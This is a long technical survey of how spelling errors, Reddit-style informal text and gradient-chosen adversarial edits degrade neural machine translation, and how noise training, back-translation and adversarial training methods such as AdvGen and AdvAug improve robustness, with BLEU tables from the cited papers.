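Even a translation model trained on flawless sentence pairs has to handle the errors people make when typing. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, showed that misspellings people can read without much trouble badly degraded the output of good systems. Most later work on the problem starts from this paper, which was published at a conference in 2018.

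### What misspellings do to a model trained on clean text

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their own model built a representation of each word from its letters, using filters that slide along the word and cover six letters at a time. They also tested two existing systems, one that used only letters and one that used subword tokens.

A program inserted four kinds of artificial errors into the source text. For natural errors, the researchers collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from essays by language learners, then replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling with one of its misspellings. The table shows how these errors affected their French model, which they had trained only on clean text.

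| Errors in the French test text | "noise" would become | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | noise | 42.54 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | nosie | 10.52 |
| Inner letters scrambled | nisoe | 9.71 |
| All letters scrambled | iones | 1.71 |
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | noide | 8.26 |
| Natural misspellings | – | 17.42 |

The subword system did no better. For German, its score fell from 34.2 to 3.4 with swapped letters and to 10.7 with natural errors. A German speaker who had never seen the test passage easily translated a text with scrambled inner letters, while the subword system left most of the German words untranslated.

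The program's swaps altered every word of four letters or more, and its typos altered every word, whereas natural misspellings replaced only about 41% of the French words. So the higher score for natural errors doesn't show that they are easier to translate.

One remedy is to correct the spelling before translating. Belinkov and Bisk ran the misspelled French through Google's spell checker and accepted its first suggestions. Google Translate's score rose from 16.7 to 21.4, still less than half of the 43.3 it reached on clean text. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, the score fell by a point.

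### The case for noise training, and how far it transfers

Noisy training data is easy to make, because a program only has to corrupt the source side of existing sentence pairs. Since "nosie" and "noise" are then paired with the same translation, the model can learn to treat them alike. This method also needs no separate spell checker, whose wrong corrections would end up in the translation model's input.

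The alternative is to build robustness into the model's design. Belinkov and Bisk represented each word by the average of its letter embeddings, which makes letter order irrelevant. The French model then scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled text. That was eight points below the standard model on clean text, and it scored only 4.3 on text with keyboard typos.

"Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation" replaces the whole training set with a corrupted copy. The paper calls this "black-box adversarial training", meaning that a program creates the errors without access to the model. But the program never checks which errors most harm the model's translations, so this is noise training in the usual sense. Methods that use the model's gradients to choose the most damaging change entered machine translation separately.

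The table shows French results for seven models with the same design. The average covers all six kinds of test text, including two not shown.

| Trained on | Clean text | All letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural misspellings | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 15.03 |
| Swapped letters | 39.01 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 | 23.20 |
| Scrambled words | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 29.60 |
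| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 19.10 |
| Natural misspellings | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 15.54 |
| Scrambled words and typos | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 | 35.51 |
| Scrambled words, typos and natural misspellings | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 35.70 |

Models became very good at handling the types of errors they had trained on. The model trained on scrambled words translated them almost as well as the ordinary model, trained without errors, translated clean text. But on keyboard typos it scored 3.11, worse than the ordinary model.

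The model's filters suggest why training on scrambled words doesn't help with typos. After this training, each filter gave nearly the same weight to every letter position, so the model effectively ignored letter order. That completely solves scrambling, but a typo changes the letters themselves. Ignoring order may even make typos harder to handle, because the model can no longer use it to guess the word. Training does carry over when the test errors are a milder form of the training errors. The model trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.46 on words with a single swap, while the one trained on swaps scored 2.72 on scrambled words.

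Mixing three kinds of noise gave the best average, 35.70, but lowered the score on clean text by about 5.6 BLEU. The average is a little misleading because three of its six conditions are forms of scrambling. Leaving natural misspellings out of the mixture lowers the average by only 0.2 points but lowers the score on natural misspellings by 13.

The training and test misspellings came from the same list, so a model could score highly on natural errors by memorising "Trozdem" as another spelling of *Trotzdem* (nevertheless). The models trained only on natural misspellings seem to have done this. In German, such a model scored 34.6 on misspelled text, about as much as the ordinary model on clean text, but only 25.8 on clean text. The program had replaced every word on the list, so the model had hardly ever seen those words spelled correctly.

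### Why artificial errors miss the real ones

To see what the artificial noise lacked, Belinkov and Bisk went through about 40 of the German misspellings by hand. In 34%, the writer had spelled the word as it sounds, as in "Tud" for *Tut*, since German speakers pronounce a final d as t. Another 32% had missing letters, as in "erfaren" for *erfahren*. None of the four artificial noises imitated either of these common types. The rest included wrong verb forms, extra letters and swapped letters. With about 40 examples, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

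Real errors follow the sounds and grammar of a language, so a program with no information about German will rarely produce realistic German errors. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that generating better artificial noise would probably require explicit information about pronunciation and grammar. A year later, another group got much better results without using that information.

### A milder mixture that does carry over

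In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) used TED talks in the same languages and reserved the same kinds of natural misspellings for testing. During training, they left each word unchanged with 60% probability. Otherwise they deleted a letter, inserted one, replaced one at random or swapped two neighbouring letters, each with 10% probability. They drew new errors each time a sentence came up. Their model was a transformer that built word representations with filters over letters, as Belinkov and Bisk's model did.

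| Source language | Words misspelled in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noise training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 | – |
| German | 10% | 27.9 | 31.3 | 54% |
| German | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 | – |
| French | 13% | 30.5 | 34.1 | 39% |
| French | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 | – |
| Czech | 6% | 24.3 | 24.9 | 19% |
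| Czech | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

Training on noise recovered between a fifth and a half of the score lost to natural misspellings, and scores on clean text changed by less than a point. In German, where about 40% of the test words were misspelled in both studies, the best of Belinkov and Bisk's models trained without natural errors scored 15.6, compared with 23.3 in this study.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference to deletions and insertions, which the earlier study had not used. Their German experiments support this. Training with deletions alone raised the score on heavily misspelled text from 12.5 to 17.4, and insertions alone raised it to 15.0. Removing deletions from the full mixture lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.0, eliminating most of the gain, while removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3 points. The German sample also fits this explanation, since a third of its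 errors were missing letters. Deletions and insertions shift every later letter by one place, so the model has to learn to recognise letter groups that are out of position.

But the choice of errors can't explain everything. Swaps alone gained 1.6 points for Karpukhin and colleagues, while Belinkov and Bisk's German model lost 0.7 points on natural errors after training on swaps. Belinkov and Bisk corrupted virtually every word and used a single corrupted copy of the training set, whose errors a model can memorise. Karpukhin and colleagues corrupted fewer than half the words, so their model still trained on correct spellings, and they made new errors at each pass. Neither group varied these settings separately, but I would guess that they matter about as much as the deletions do.

 

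Another experiment supports the suspicion about memorisation. Karpukhin and colleagues split the natural misspellings in two, trained on one part and tested on the other. The result was much the same as training without noise, perhaps because the list was too limited for the model to learn anything general. Random errors were less realistic but worked better because they were so varied.

How closely synthetic errors resemble real ones still matters to some extent. A single deletion, insertion, replacement or swap accounts for about 66% of the German misspellings but only 35% of the French ones, and noise training recovered more translation quality in German. Czech is the exception, because these edits account for 55% of its misspellings, yet it recovered the least. Most of its single-letter errors are replacements, and learners of Czech tend to confuse particular letters, such as z and s.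 A program that replaces letters at random will seldom produce those errors.

### Grammatical errors and the price on clean text

Grammatical errors show the same limited transfer. In *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) translated English into Spanish after inserting one error per sentence. The error was either a missing letter or a wrong article, preposition, noun number or verb form. They based the grammatical errors on corrected student essays. Using a singular noun for a plural, or the reverse, lowered the score the most, from 33.0 to 29.3, probably because a noun's number also affects other words in a Spanish sentence.

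Adding training sentences with wrong noun numbers raised the score on such sentences to 31.0 but slightly lowered it on sentences with a missing letter. Adding sentences with a missing letter raised the score by 1.8 points on sentences with that error and by 0.2 on those with wrong noun numbers. Adding a mixture of all five error types raised both scores by 1.3 points and made almost no difference for the other three types, which had done less harm to begin with.

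The loss on clean text depended mostly on whether clean text stayed in the training set. Models trained only on sentences with errors lost 1.8 to 2.6 points on clean text. When the researchers kept a clean copy of every sentence alongside the corrupted one, the loss was only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Belinkov and Bisk could therefore probably have avoided much of their loss on clean text.

Training on the five-error mixture raised scores on real sentences by learners of English by 0.6 points according to the results table (the discussion gives 1.4), but lowered them by 0.8 points on the corrected versions of the same sentences. It is therefore worthwhile only if most users make such errors.

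When input is very damaged, it can be worth accepting a larger loss of quality on clean text. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) describes models for ancient manuscripts with gaps and scanning errors. Models trained with little or no noise lost about 20% of their scores on average as the damage increased, while those trained with heavy noise lost about 6% but did worse on clean manuscripts. The test damage was of the same kind as the training damage, so the results don't show whether the benefit carries over to other errors.

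### Reddit comments are a different problem

All of these misspellings were added to text that was otherwise well edited. For *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) instead collected comments from Reddit and paid professionals to translate them between English and French and between English and Japanese. To find noisy comments, they looked for words missing from standard training data (except in Japanese) and for lines to which a language model trained on clean text assigned very low probability. The resulting dataset has about 1,000 test sentences and between 6,000 and 36,000 training sentences in each direction.

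A standard French-to-English model scored 28.9 BLEU on news and 23.3 on the Reddit comments. Yet the English comments contain only about 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words, compared with 0.2 in news. Much of the other noise is slang ("tbh" for "to be honest"), words from other languages ("This is so kawaii"), emojis, jargon and swearing. Writers use many of these on purpose, and *When the Gold Standard isn’t Necessarily Standard* (2025) also distinguishes mistakes from devices that convey style or feeling.

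The noise mixture that had worked well on misspellings made little difference on Reddit text. Karpukhin and colleagues' score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Random deletions don't turn *catholique* into "catho", the usual French slang for a Catholic, and Reddit text has few ordinary misspellings for the model to get right. In an earlier version of their paper, they also tested TED talks with only 2% to 3% of the words misspelled, roughly Reddit's rate, and noise training raised the score by 0.2 points in German and 1.2 in French.

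Training on real Reddit translations helped much more. One pass through the MTNT training pairs raised Michel and Neubig's French-to-English BLEU score from 23.3 to 30.3. Part of the gain is probably due to style. Before the extra training, the model wrote "I do not" where the reference translations had "I don't", which BLEU counts as an error. The model's understanding improved less. After the extra training, it translated a comment meaning "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" as "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?"

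### Inserted errors against Reddit data

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches directly in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*. They started with a small French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings and trained it further on 100,000 sentence pairs prepared in different ways. They then also trained some of the models on the real MTNT pairs.

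| Further training | BLEU on MTNT | BLEU after also training on all MTNT pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 23.7 |
| Clean TED talks | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| Parliament text with inserted errors | 13.5 | 25.1 |
| Parliament text, French side translated to English and back | 18.7 | 24.8 |
| The same, translated with a Reddit tag | 20.5 | 25.8 |

The inserted errors were spelling and grammar mistakes, swear words and emoticons, at roughly the rates found on Reddit. On their own, they lowered the score by 0.9 points. The program also inserted them on the English side, so the model was learning to produce some of them. This makes the test harsher than one with noise only on the source side.

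Translating the French into English and back gained four to six points. Vaibhav and colleagues credit the quality of the resulting noise, since the final model had not trained on any Reddit pairs. But the two models used for the translation had trained on Reddit pairs, and their French had picked up Reddit's informal style, especially when a tag was used to prompt it. Reddit data therefore reached the final model indirectly, so the gain is better evidence for back-translation into the right style than for noise.

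Inserted errors look more useful in the last column, where the model had also trained on real Reddit pairs. There they added 1.3 points, compared with 0.4 for clean TED talks and 2.0 for the tagged translations. A one-point difference on about 1,000 sentences is weak evidence, but noise may help a little after the model has learned the vocabulary.

### What won the 2019 competition

In 2019, the WMT conference held a competition on translating Reddit comments, which drew 23 entries from 11 teams. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports that Naver Labs Europe had the highest BLEU score in all four translation directions and the highest human ratings in three. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux, 2019) gives the winning team's scores step by step.

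| System | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| Large transformer, filtered public data | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Plus MTNT pairs, with tags for each source of data | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Plus back-translations and inserted errors | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Plus combining four models | 47.9 | 41.4 |

A larger model and far more data produced about two thirds of the improvement from French to English, and a larger share from English to French, before the team did anything specific to Reddit. Back-translation and inserted errors together added two points. Bérard and colleagues write that their robustness techniques, including inserted errors, "had little to no impact on BLEU scores".

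Cleaning the training data mattered more. Their first French-to-English model left 126 test sentences in French and hallucinated on 46, in one case translating a friendly remark as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!" Removing pairs in the wrong language and pairs with very unequal lengths raised the score from 34.4 to 39.6. Khayrallah and Koehn had also found these faults very damaging, and here they harmed a system built for noisy input more than the noisy input did.

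The competition is weaker evidence against noise training than it looks. Bérard and colleagues put one tag on training sentences with inserted errors and a different tag, meant for real text, on every test sentence. The back-translation experiments had shown that tags let a model keep two kinds of input apart, so this model may not have applied what it learned from the corrupted sentences to the test. Better handling of rare phenomena could also hardly have changed the BLEU score, because the team counted only five emojis and 36 unusually capitalised words in a test set of about 1,000 sentences. By contrast, changing the style of quotation marks and apostrophes in their French output raised BLEU by five points.

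Other entries suggest the same conclusion, but they don't isolate the effect of noise training either. The runner-up for French, from Charles University in Prague, used a strong transformer, back-translations and extra training on MTNT. A team from Carnegie Mellon added a component that first rewrote the noisy sentence as a clean one, but attributed its gains to the additional training data. Li and colleagues suggested that future competitions should separate the effect of noise from that of unfamiliar subject matter and style. MTNT cannot be used for this because it has no corrected versions of the comments, as *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) points out.

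### Real users, with and without their mistakes

*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) uses a Czech test set of 2,223 sentences that people had typed into an online translation service. Each sentence has a manually corrected copy and a human translation into English, so any difference in score between the original and corrected versions must come from the errors.

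The researchers used corrected texts by schoolchildren, language learners and people in web discussions to measure how often Czech writers leave out accents, misspell words, use the wrong ending or misplace a comma. A program then inserted errors at those rates, and the researchers trained the model on a mixture of clean and corrupted text.

| System | Sentences as typed | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
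| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean and corrupted text | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Noise training recovered 3.7 of the 7.6 points lost to errors, and lowered the score on corrected sentences by 0.4. This is the best evidence that artificial errors can prepare a model for real ones. Karpukhin and colleagues recovered less in Czech with random errors (20%, compared with about half here), but the models and test sets differ too much to attribute the gap to realistic errors alone. In simulated tests, Náplava and colleagues found that the number of errors mattered far more than the mix of types.

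Automatic correction recovered only 0.8 points, though it did better than noise training on tasks with little training data, such as finding names in a text. A translation model trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs can apparently learn to handle errors itself, and it avoids the false corrections that a separate program makes.

Whether noise training helps depends on how many errors users make. In the simulated tests, it began to outperform clean training somewhere below about 5% of words changed. Czech schoolchildren's essays are just above that level, at 5.8%, and Czech web discussions are well above it, at 15.6%. English Reddit comments, with 2.2 spelling errors and 0.6 grammatical errors per 100 words, are probably below it.

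## Training against the model's own weak points

Noise training damages words at random, so a change that would ruin a translation may never come up. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) describes a 2017 case in which Facebook's system confused two Arabic words that differ by a single character and translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. Adversarial training uses the model itself to search for such damaging changes, then trains the model on them.

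### Minimising the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. In adversarial training, an attacker first makes a small change to each example, and training minimises the loss that the most damaging change produces. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ in S

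Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the input, y for the correct output and L for the loss. δ is the attacker's change, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, with the model held fixed, and the outer minimisation is training on the attacked examples. Each update shifts the model's weak points, so the attack starts over for every batch.

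The definition of robustness depends on S, the set of allowed changes. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by at most a small fixed amount. If the loss stays low for every change in S, no attack from S can succeed. Noise training cannot guarantee this because it only samples changes from S.

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to move each pixel. Mądry and colleagues took repeated small steps in that direction and brought the image back into S whenever it left. They started from many random points and found different attacks with almost the same loss, which suggests that attackers who rely on gradients won't find much stronger ones. Under their strongest attacks, the trained networks recognised more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small colour photographs. The networks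 had to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

### Why words are harder than pixels

A word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A translation model turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. But a step along the gradient almost never ends at a token's embedding.

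An invented example shows the problem. The sentence is *Die Bank hat am Donnerstag die Zinsen erneut erhöht* ("The bank raised interest rates again on Thursday"), and each embedding has only two numbers. *Erneut* (again) is at (1.0, 1.0), and the gradient of the loss there is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. A step of length 0.5 along the gradient leads to (1.4, 1.3). The other words that would fit the sentence are elsewhere:

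| Candidate | Embedding | Shift from *erneut* | Shift times gradient | Cosine with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wieder* (again) | (1.5, 1.2) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| *deutlich* (sharply) | (2.0, 0.8) | (1.0, −0.2) | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| *nochmals* (once more) | (0.6, 1.1) | (−0.4, 0.1) | −0.26 | −0.63 |

The fourth column estimates how much each replacement would raise the loss. For *wieder*, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The cosine divides this estimate by the length of the shift, so it measures only the direction.

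One solution is to train on the point (1.4, 1.3) even though no sentence contains it. The other is to use the gradient to choose a real word, which would be *deutlich* if chosen by estimated loss and *wieder* if chosen by direction.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained on the points between words. They computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the embeddings of a text, strung together, and shifted the embeddings by

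r = ε · g / ‖g‖

where ε sets the length of the shift. Their training objective adds the loss on the shifted text to the ordinary loss. A model could make such shifts harmless by learning enormous embeddings, so they also normalised the embeddings to a fixed scale.

A network was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Adversarial training lowered its error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random shifts lowered it only to 7.20%. Random shifts help less because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The average review had 239 words, each with an embedding of 256 numbers, so the space had about 61,000 dimensions. In a space that large, a random step typically moves only about 1/250 as far along the gradient as an adversarial step of the same length.

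Virtual adversarial training, a variant, doesn't need the correct answer. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's output probabilities, then trains the model to keep them unchanged under that shift. Because this also works on unlabelled reviews, it reduced the error rate further, to 5.91%. But on a set of very short reviews with few labels, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

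Miyato and colleagues presented their method as regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. They did not present it as a defence, since an attacker can type words but presumably cannot alter the embeddings directly.

Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono (2019), in *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation*, applied both versions to translation models trained on about 200,000 pairs from TED talks. Both the encoder and the decoder have embeddings, since the decoder takes the words generated so far as input, and shifting both sets worked best. For English to German with a transformer, the version that uses the correct answer gained about half a BLEU point, and the virtual version gained 0.9 to 1.0. Averaged over four translation directions and two test sets, the virtual version gained 0.9 points. Each score is an average over five models.

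Sato and colleagues suggest that the ordinary version performs worse because of "label leaking". The shift depends on the reference translation, so it can give the model hints about that translation. They tested only on clean text, so their results are evidence of regularisation but don't measure robustness.

### Choosing a real replacement

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to choose real changes to the text. For a model that reads letters, they estimated the effect of replacing letter a with letter b as

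∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where J is the loss and x_a and x_b are the inputs that switch the two letters on. This is the "shift times gradient" of the example. A single backward pass through the network gives the estimate for every possible replacement at every position, which would otherwise take a separate run of the model for each one.

They compared several kinds of training on a network that sorts news articles by subject. At test time, the attacker could change up to 10% of the letters.

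| Training | Errors on clean articles | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| Random letter changes added | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| Shifted embeddings | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| Letter changes chosen by gradient | 7.7% | 69.3% |

Training on real changes worked better than training on shifted embeddings on both measures. More than two thirds of the attacks still succeeded, partly because the attacker at test time searched more thoroughly than the one used in training.

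The later paper by Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou applied the method to translation, using the same kind of letter-based model as Belinkov and Bisk. The gradient gave only rough estimates of the true increase in loss, with a rank correlation of only 0.61. Even so, the experiment is a rare direct comparison of random and adversarial errors. Both training methods replaced, inserted, deleted and swapped letters in the same proportions, but one made these edits at random and the other chose them by gradient. The table gives BLEU scores for French to English.

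| Trained on | Clean text | Natural misspellings | Keyboard typos | Random edits | Edits chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Edits chosen by gradient | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |

Training on random edits made the model robust to random edits but not to adversarial ones. Training on adversarial edits made it equally robust to both. Adversarial training also helped more than random training with real human misspellings, by 2.1 points in French, 1.5 in German and 1.4 in Czech.

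The comparison is flawed because the adversarial model also trained on the clean sentences, while the other model seems to have trained only on corrupted ones, as Belinkov and Bisk's models did. This probably explains the other model's lower score on clean text and may explain some of the difference on misspellings, but it can hardly explain the 18-point gap under attack. Adversarial training took three times as long as ordinary training.

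### Stability training, a forerunner with random changes

Models that read whole words or subword tokens have similar weaknesses. In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) replaced one word in each Chinese test sentence with a synonym. About 70% of the English translations changed, and the new translations scored only 79 BLEU against the old ones.

Their remedy, adversarial stability training, alters sentences at random, so it is a form of noise training. "Adversarial" here refers to a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to detect from the encoder's output whether the input was clean or altered. The encoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. The full objective adds three losses with equal weight: the translation loss on the clean sentence, the translation loss on the altered sentence, and the discriminator's loss, whose sign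 is reversed for the encoder.

One version replaces a fifth of the words, and the other adds a little random noise to every embedding. The published formula does little to ensure that the replacements have similar meanings, as they are supposed to. It makes the probability of choosing a word proportional to e raised to the cosine between its embedding and the original word's. A close synonym with a cosine of 0.8 is only 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as an unrelated word with a cosine of 0, and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of unrelated words.

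On Chinese to English, a recurrent network improved from 41.4 to 43.6 BLEU with word replacements and to 44.4 with noisy embeddings. Training on clean and altered sentences without the discriminator reached 42.9, so the discriminator added only 0.7 points to the word-replacement result.

When the researchers replaced five words in each test sentence, the gain from training on replacements grew from 2.2 to 9.4 points. With five deletions or swaps, the gain was only about three points, so here too robustness carried over poorly to other kinds of error.

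### AdvGen, step by step

A year later, Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, let the gradient choose the words. Their algorithm, AdvGen, first attacks the source sentence:

1. It picks a quarter of the source words at random.
2. For each of them, a language model that reads the sentence in both directions proposes the ten most probable words for that position. This keeps the sentence plausible and saves the program from searching the whole vocabulary.
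3. The program computes the gradient of the translation loss with respect to the original word's embedding.
4. It takes the candidate whose shift has the highest cosine with that gradient.

In the invented example, AdvGen would replace *erneut* with *wieder* and keep the English translation as the correct answer. It would not choose *deutlich*, which raises the estimated loss more but would make that translation wrong. This is luck, because the cosine rule does not favour synonyms.

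AdvGen then replaces some of the words in the decoder's input but leaves the words it has to predict unchanged. It does this because a decoder normally reads the correct earlier words of the human translation during training, but in use it reads its own earlier words, which are more likely to contain errors when the source sentence is disturbed. For example, the decoder might read "The bank raised interest rates further" instead of "The bank raised interest rates again" and still have to predict "on Thursday".

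The decoder positions come from the attention weights, which measure how strongly the model connects each target word to each source word. With M_ij for the weight between source word i and target word j, the probability of choosing position j is

P(j) = Σᵢ M_ij / Σₖ Σᵢ M_ik

where i runs over the replaced source words only and k over all the target words. A change to *erneut* would thus make "again" a likely choice. Half the target words are replaced in this way for Chinese to English. An equal mixture of a language model and the translation model proposes the candidates, and the gradient decides between them as before, this time using the loss on the altered source.

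If x′ is the altered source and z′ the altered decoder input, the whole training loss for a sentence pair is

−log P(y|x) − log P(y|x′, z′) + the losses of the two language models

The language models share their embeddings with the translation model and train along with it. No gradients flow back through the choice of words. Cheng and colleagues report at most 20% extra training time.

This only roughly approximates the min-max objective. The program considers ten candidates per position, picks each replacement independently, and relies on a linear estimate of the loss. The words it picks probably increase the loss, but they may not be the ones that increase it most.

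### Better translation or more robustness?

On the clean WMT 2014 English-to-German news test set, AdvGen raised the large transformer's score from 28.40 to 30.01 BLEU and the smaller standard transformer's from 27.30 to 28.34. For Chinese to English, the standard transformer improved from 44.59 to 46.95 on the validation set and by 1.8 to 2.8 points on five test sets. When two versions of one system differ by this much, people usually prefer the translations from the higher-scoring version.

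To test robustness, Cheng and colleagues replaced words in the Chinese validation set with words that have similar embeddings. They made 100 altered versions of each sentence and kept the one that a language model scored highest. With 15% of the words replaced, the AdvGen model scored 39.89 and the ordinary transformer 35.71, a difference of 4.18 points. The AdvGen model already led by 2.36 points on clean text, so only 1.82 points of the difference came from losing less to the noise. Its score fell by 7.06 points, while the ordinary transformer's fell by 8.88. With 10% of the words replaced, the AdvGen model's loss was only half a point smaller.

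Another measurement compares each model's output on altered sentences with its own output on clean ones, which leaves out the difference in clean quality. With 15% of the words replaced, the ordinary model scored 52.5 and the AdvGen model scored 60.7, meaning that the AdvGen model's translations changed less.

The altered test sentences resemble the ones AdvGen produces in training, with plausible words in place of the originals. But they don't come from an attack on the finished model, so the experiment doesn't measure worst-case performance, which the min-max objective is meant to improve.

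### Which of the two attacks does the work

Cheng and colleagues also trained models with parts of the method missing. The scores are for clean Chinese validation text.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 |
| Plus language-model losses | 45.08 |
| Plus language-model losses and adversarial source words | 45.23 |
| Plus language-model losses and adversarial decoder inputs | 46.26 |
| Both attacks, without language-model losses | 46.61 |
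| Everything | 46.95 |

Attacking the decoder's input adds 1.18 points by itself, while attacking the source adds only 0.15, even though one would expect the source attack to make a model robust to faulty input. Adding the source attack to the decoder attack gains a further 0.69 points, so the two support each other.

The decoder attack helps even when it replaces three quarters of the decoder's input words. With the source untouched, the model still scored 46.14. This may be because the decoder has to rely more on the source sentence when the words before it are unreliable. Replacing half the source words and none of the decoder's input words lowered the score to 44.25, slightly below ordinary training.

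The table doesn't show how much the gradient contributes, because it has no row for random picks from the same candidates. The nearest comparison is SwitchOut, an earlier method that replaces random words in both the source and target sentences. Cheng and colleagues ran it on the same transformer and got 45.47, 1.14 points below AdvGen without the language-model losses. AdvGen's more plausible candidates probably account for some of that difference, so the gradient may contribute well under a point.

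### AdvAug, between adversarial sentences

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvAug*, combined the two answers to the problem of discrete words. They found AdvGen's sentences unnatural and not varied enough. AdvAug therefore makes two adversarial versions of a sentence and trains on a weighted average of their embeddings:

e = λ · e′ + (1 − λ) · e″

The weight λ is random but usually close to one half. If one version of the German sentence has *wieder* and the other has *deutlich*, the midpoint is (1.75, 1.0), which again matches no word. The target is the model's own output probabilities for the clean sentence, much as in virtual adversarial training. AdvAug also averages pairs of unrelated real sentences, along with their targets, a technique researchers had borrowed from image classification.

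On the Chinese validation set, averaging adversarial versions reached 47.89 BLEU, and adding the averaged real sentences brought it to 49.26. Training on two adversarial versions without averaging them gave no gain over AdvGen. For English to German, the standard-sized transformer improved from 27.30 to 29.57 BLEU. Training took about 3.3 times as long as usual.

The extra time would not have helped the ordinary model, whose validation score peaked after about 20,000 training steps and then fell. With AdvAug, the score did not drop significantly even after 100,000 steps. One would expect this of a regulariser, and the Chinese–English training set, with 1.2 million pairs, is small enough for overfitting to matter.

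Both Google papers used the same noisy test, which allows a comparison of all the methods for word-based models:

| Training | Clean text | 15% of words replaced | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 35.71 | 20% |
| Shifted source embeddings | 45.11 | 36.44 | 19% |
| Shifted source and target embeddings | 45.75 | 38.78 | 15% |
| Stability training, random word changes | 45.78 | 38.46 | 16% |
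| AdvGen | 46.95 | 39.89 | 15% |
| AdvAug | 49.26 | 41.76 | 15% |

Four different methods reduce the share of the score lost to noise from 20% to about 15%, and one of them makes its changes at random. AdvAug is clearly the best system on noisy text because it starts from a higher score on clean text. Choosing the errors by gradient therefore seems to improve translation without making models much more resistant to mild random replacements than random changes do. The difference was large in the letter-based experiment, but the test there was an attack on the model itself.

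### Together with back-translation

Back-translation adds new human-written sentences on the target side, while adversarial training varies sentence pairs the model already has. If the two help in different ways, their gains should add up. Cheng and colleagues back-translated about 1.2 million English news sentences for the Chinese–English experiments.

| Training | Validation set | Average of five test sets |
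|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 44.59 | 42.7 |
| Plus back-translations | 46.39 | 44.9 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 45.0 |
| AdvGen plus back-translations | 47.74 | 46.5 |
| AdvAug | 49.26 | 47.1 |
| AdvAug plus back-translations | 49.98 | 48.4 |

Without any new text, AdvGen did about as well as back-translation. Combining the two gained 3.15 points on the validation set and 3.8 on the test sets, less than the 4.16 and 4.35 points their separate gains add up to. Some overlap makes sense, since Sennrich and colleagues had found that back-translation also keeps a model from memorising a small training set.

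Sato and colleagues found that the gains from back-translation and virtual adversarial training did not overlap. On TED talks, back-translation alone gained 1.2 points on average, virtual adversarial training alone gained 0.9, and the two together gained 2.5. Back-translated sources already contain errors, however, and for those pairs AdvAug reduced the share of replaced words to 10% on each side.

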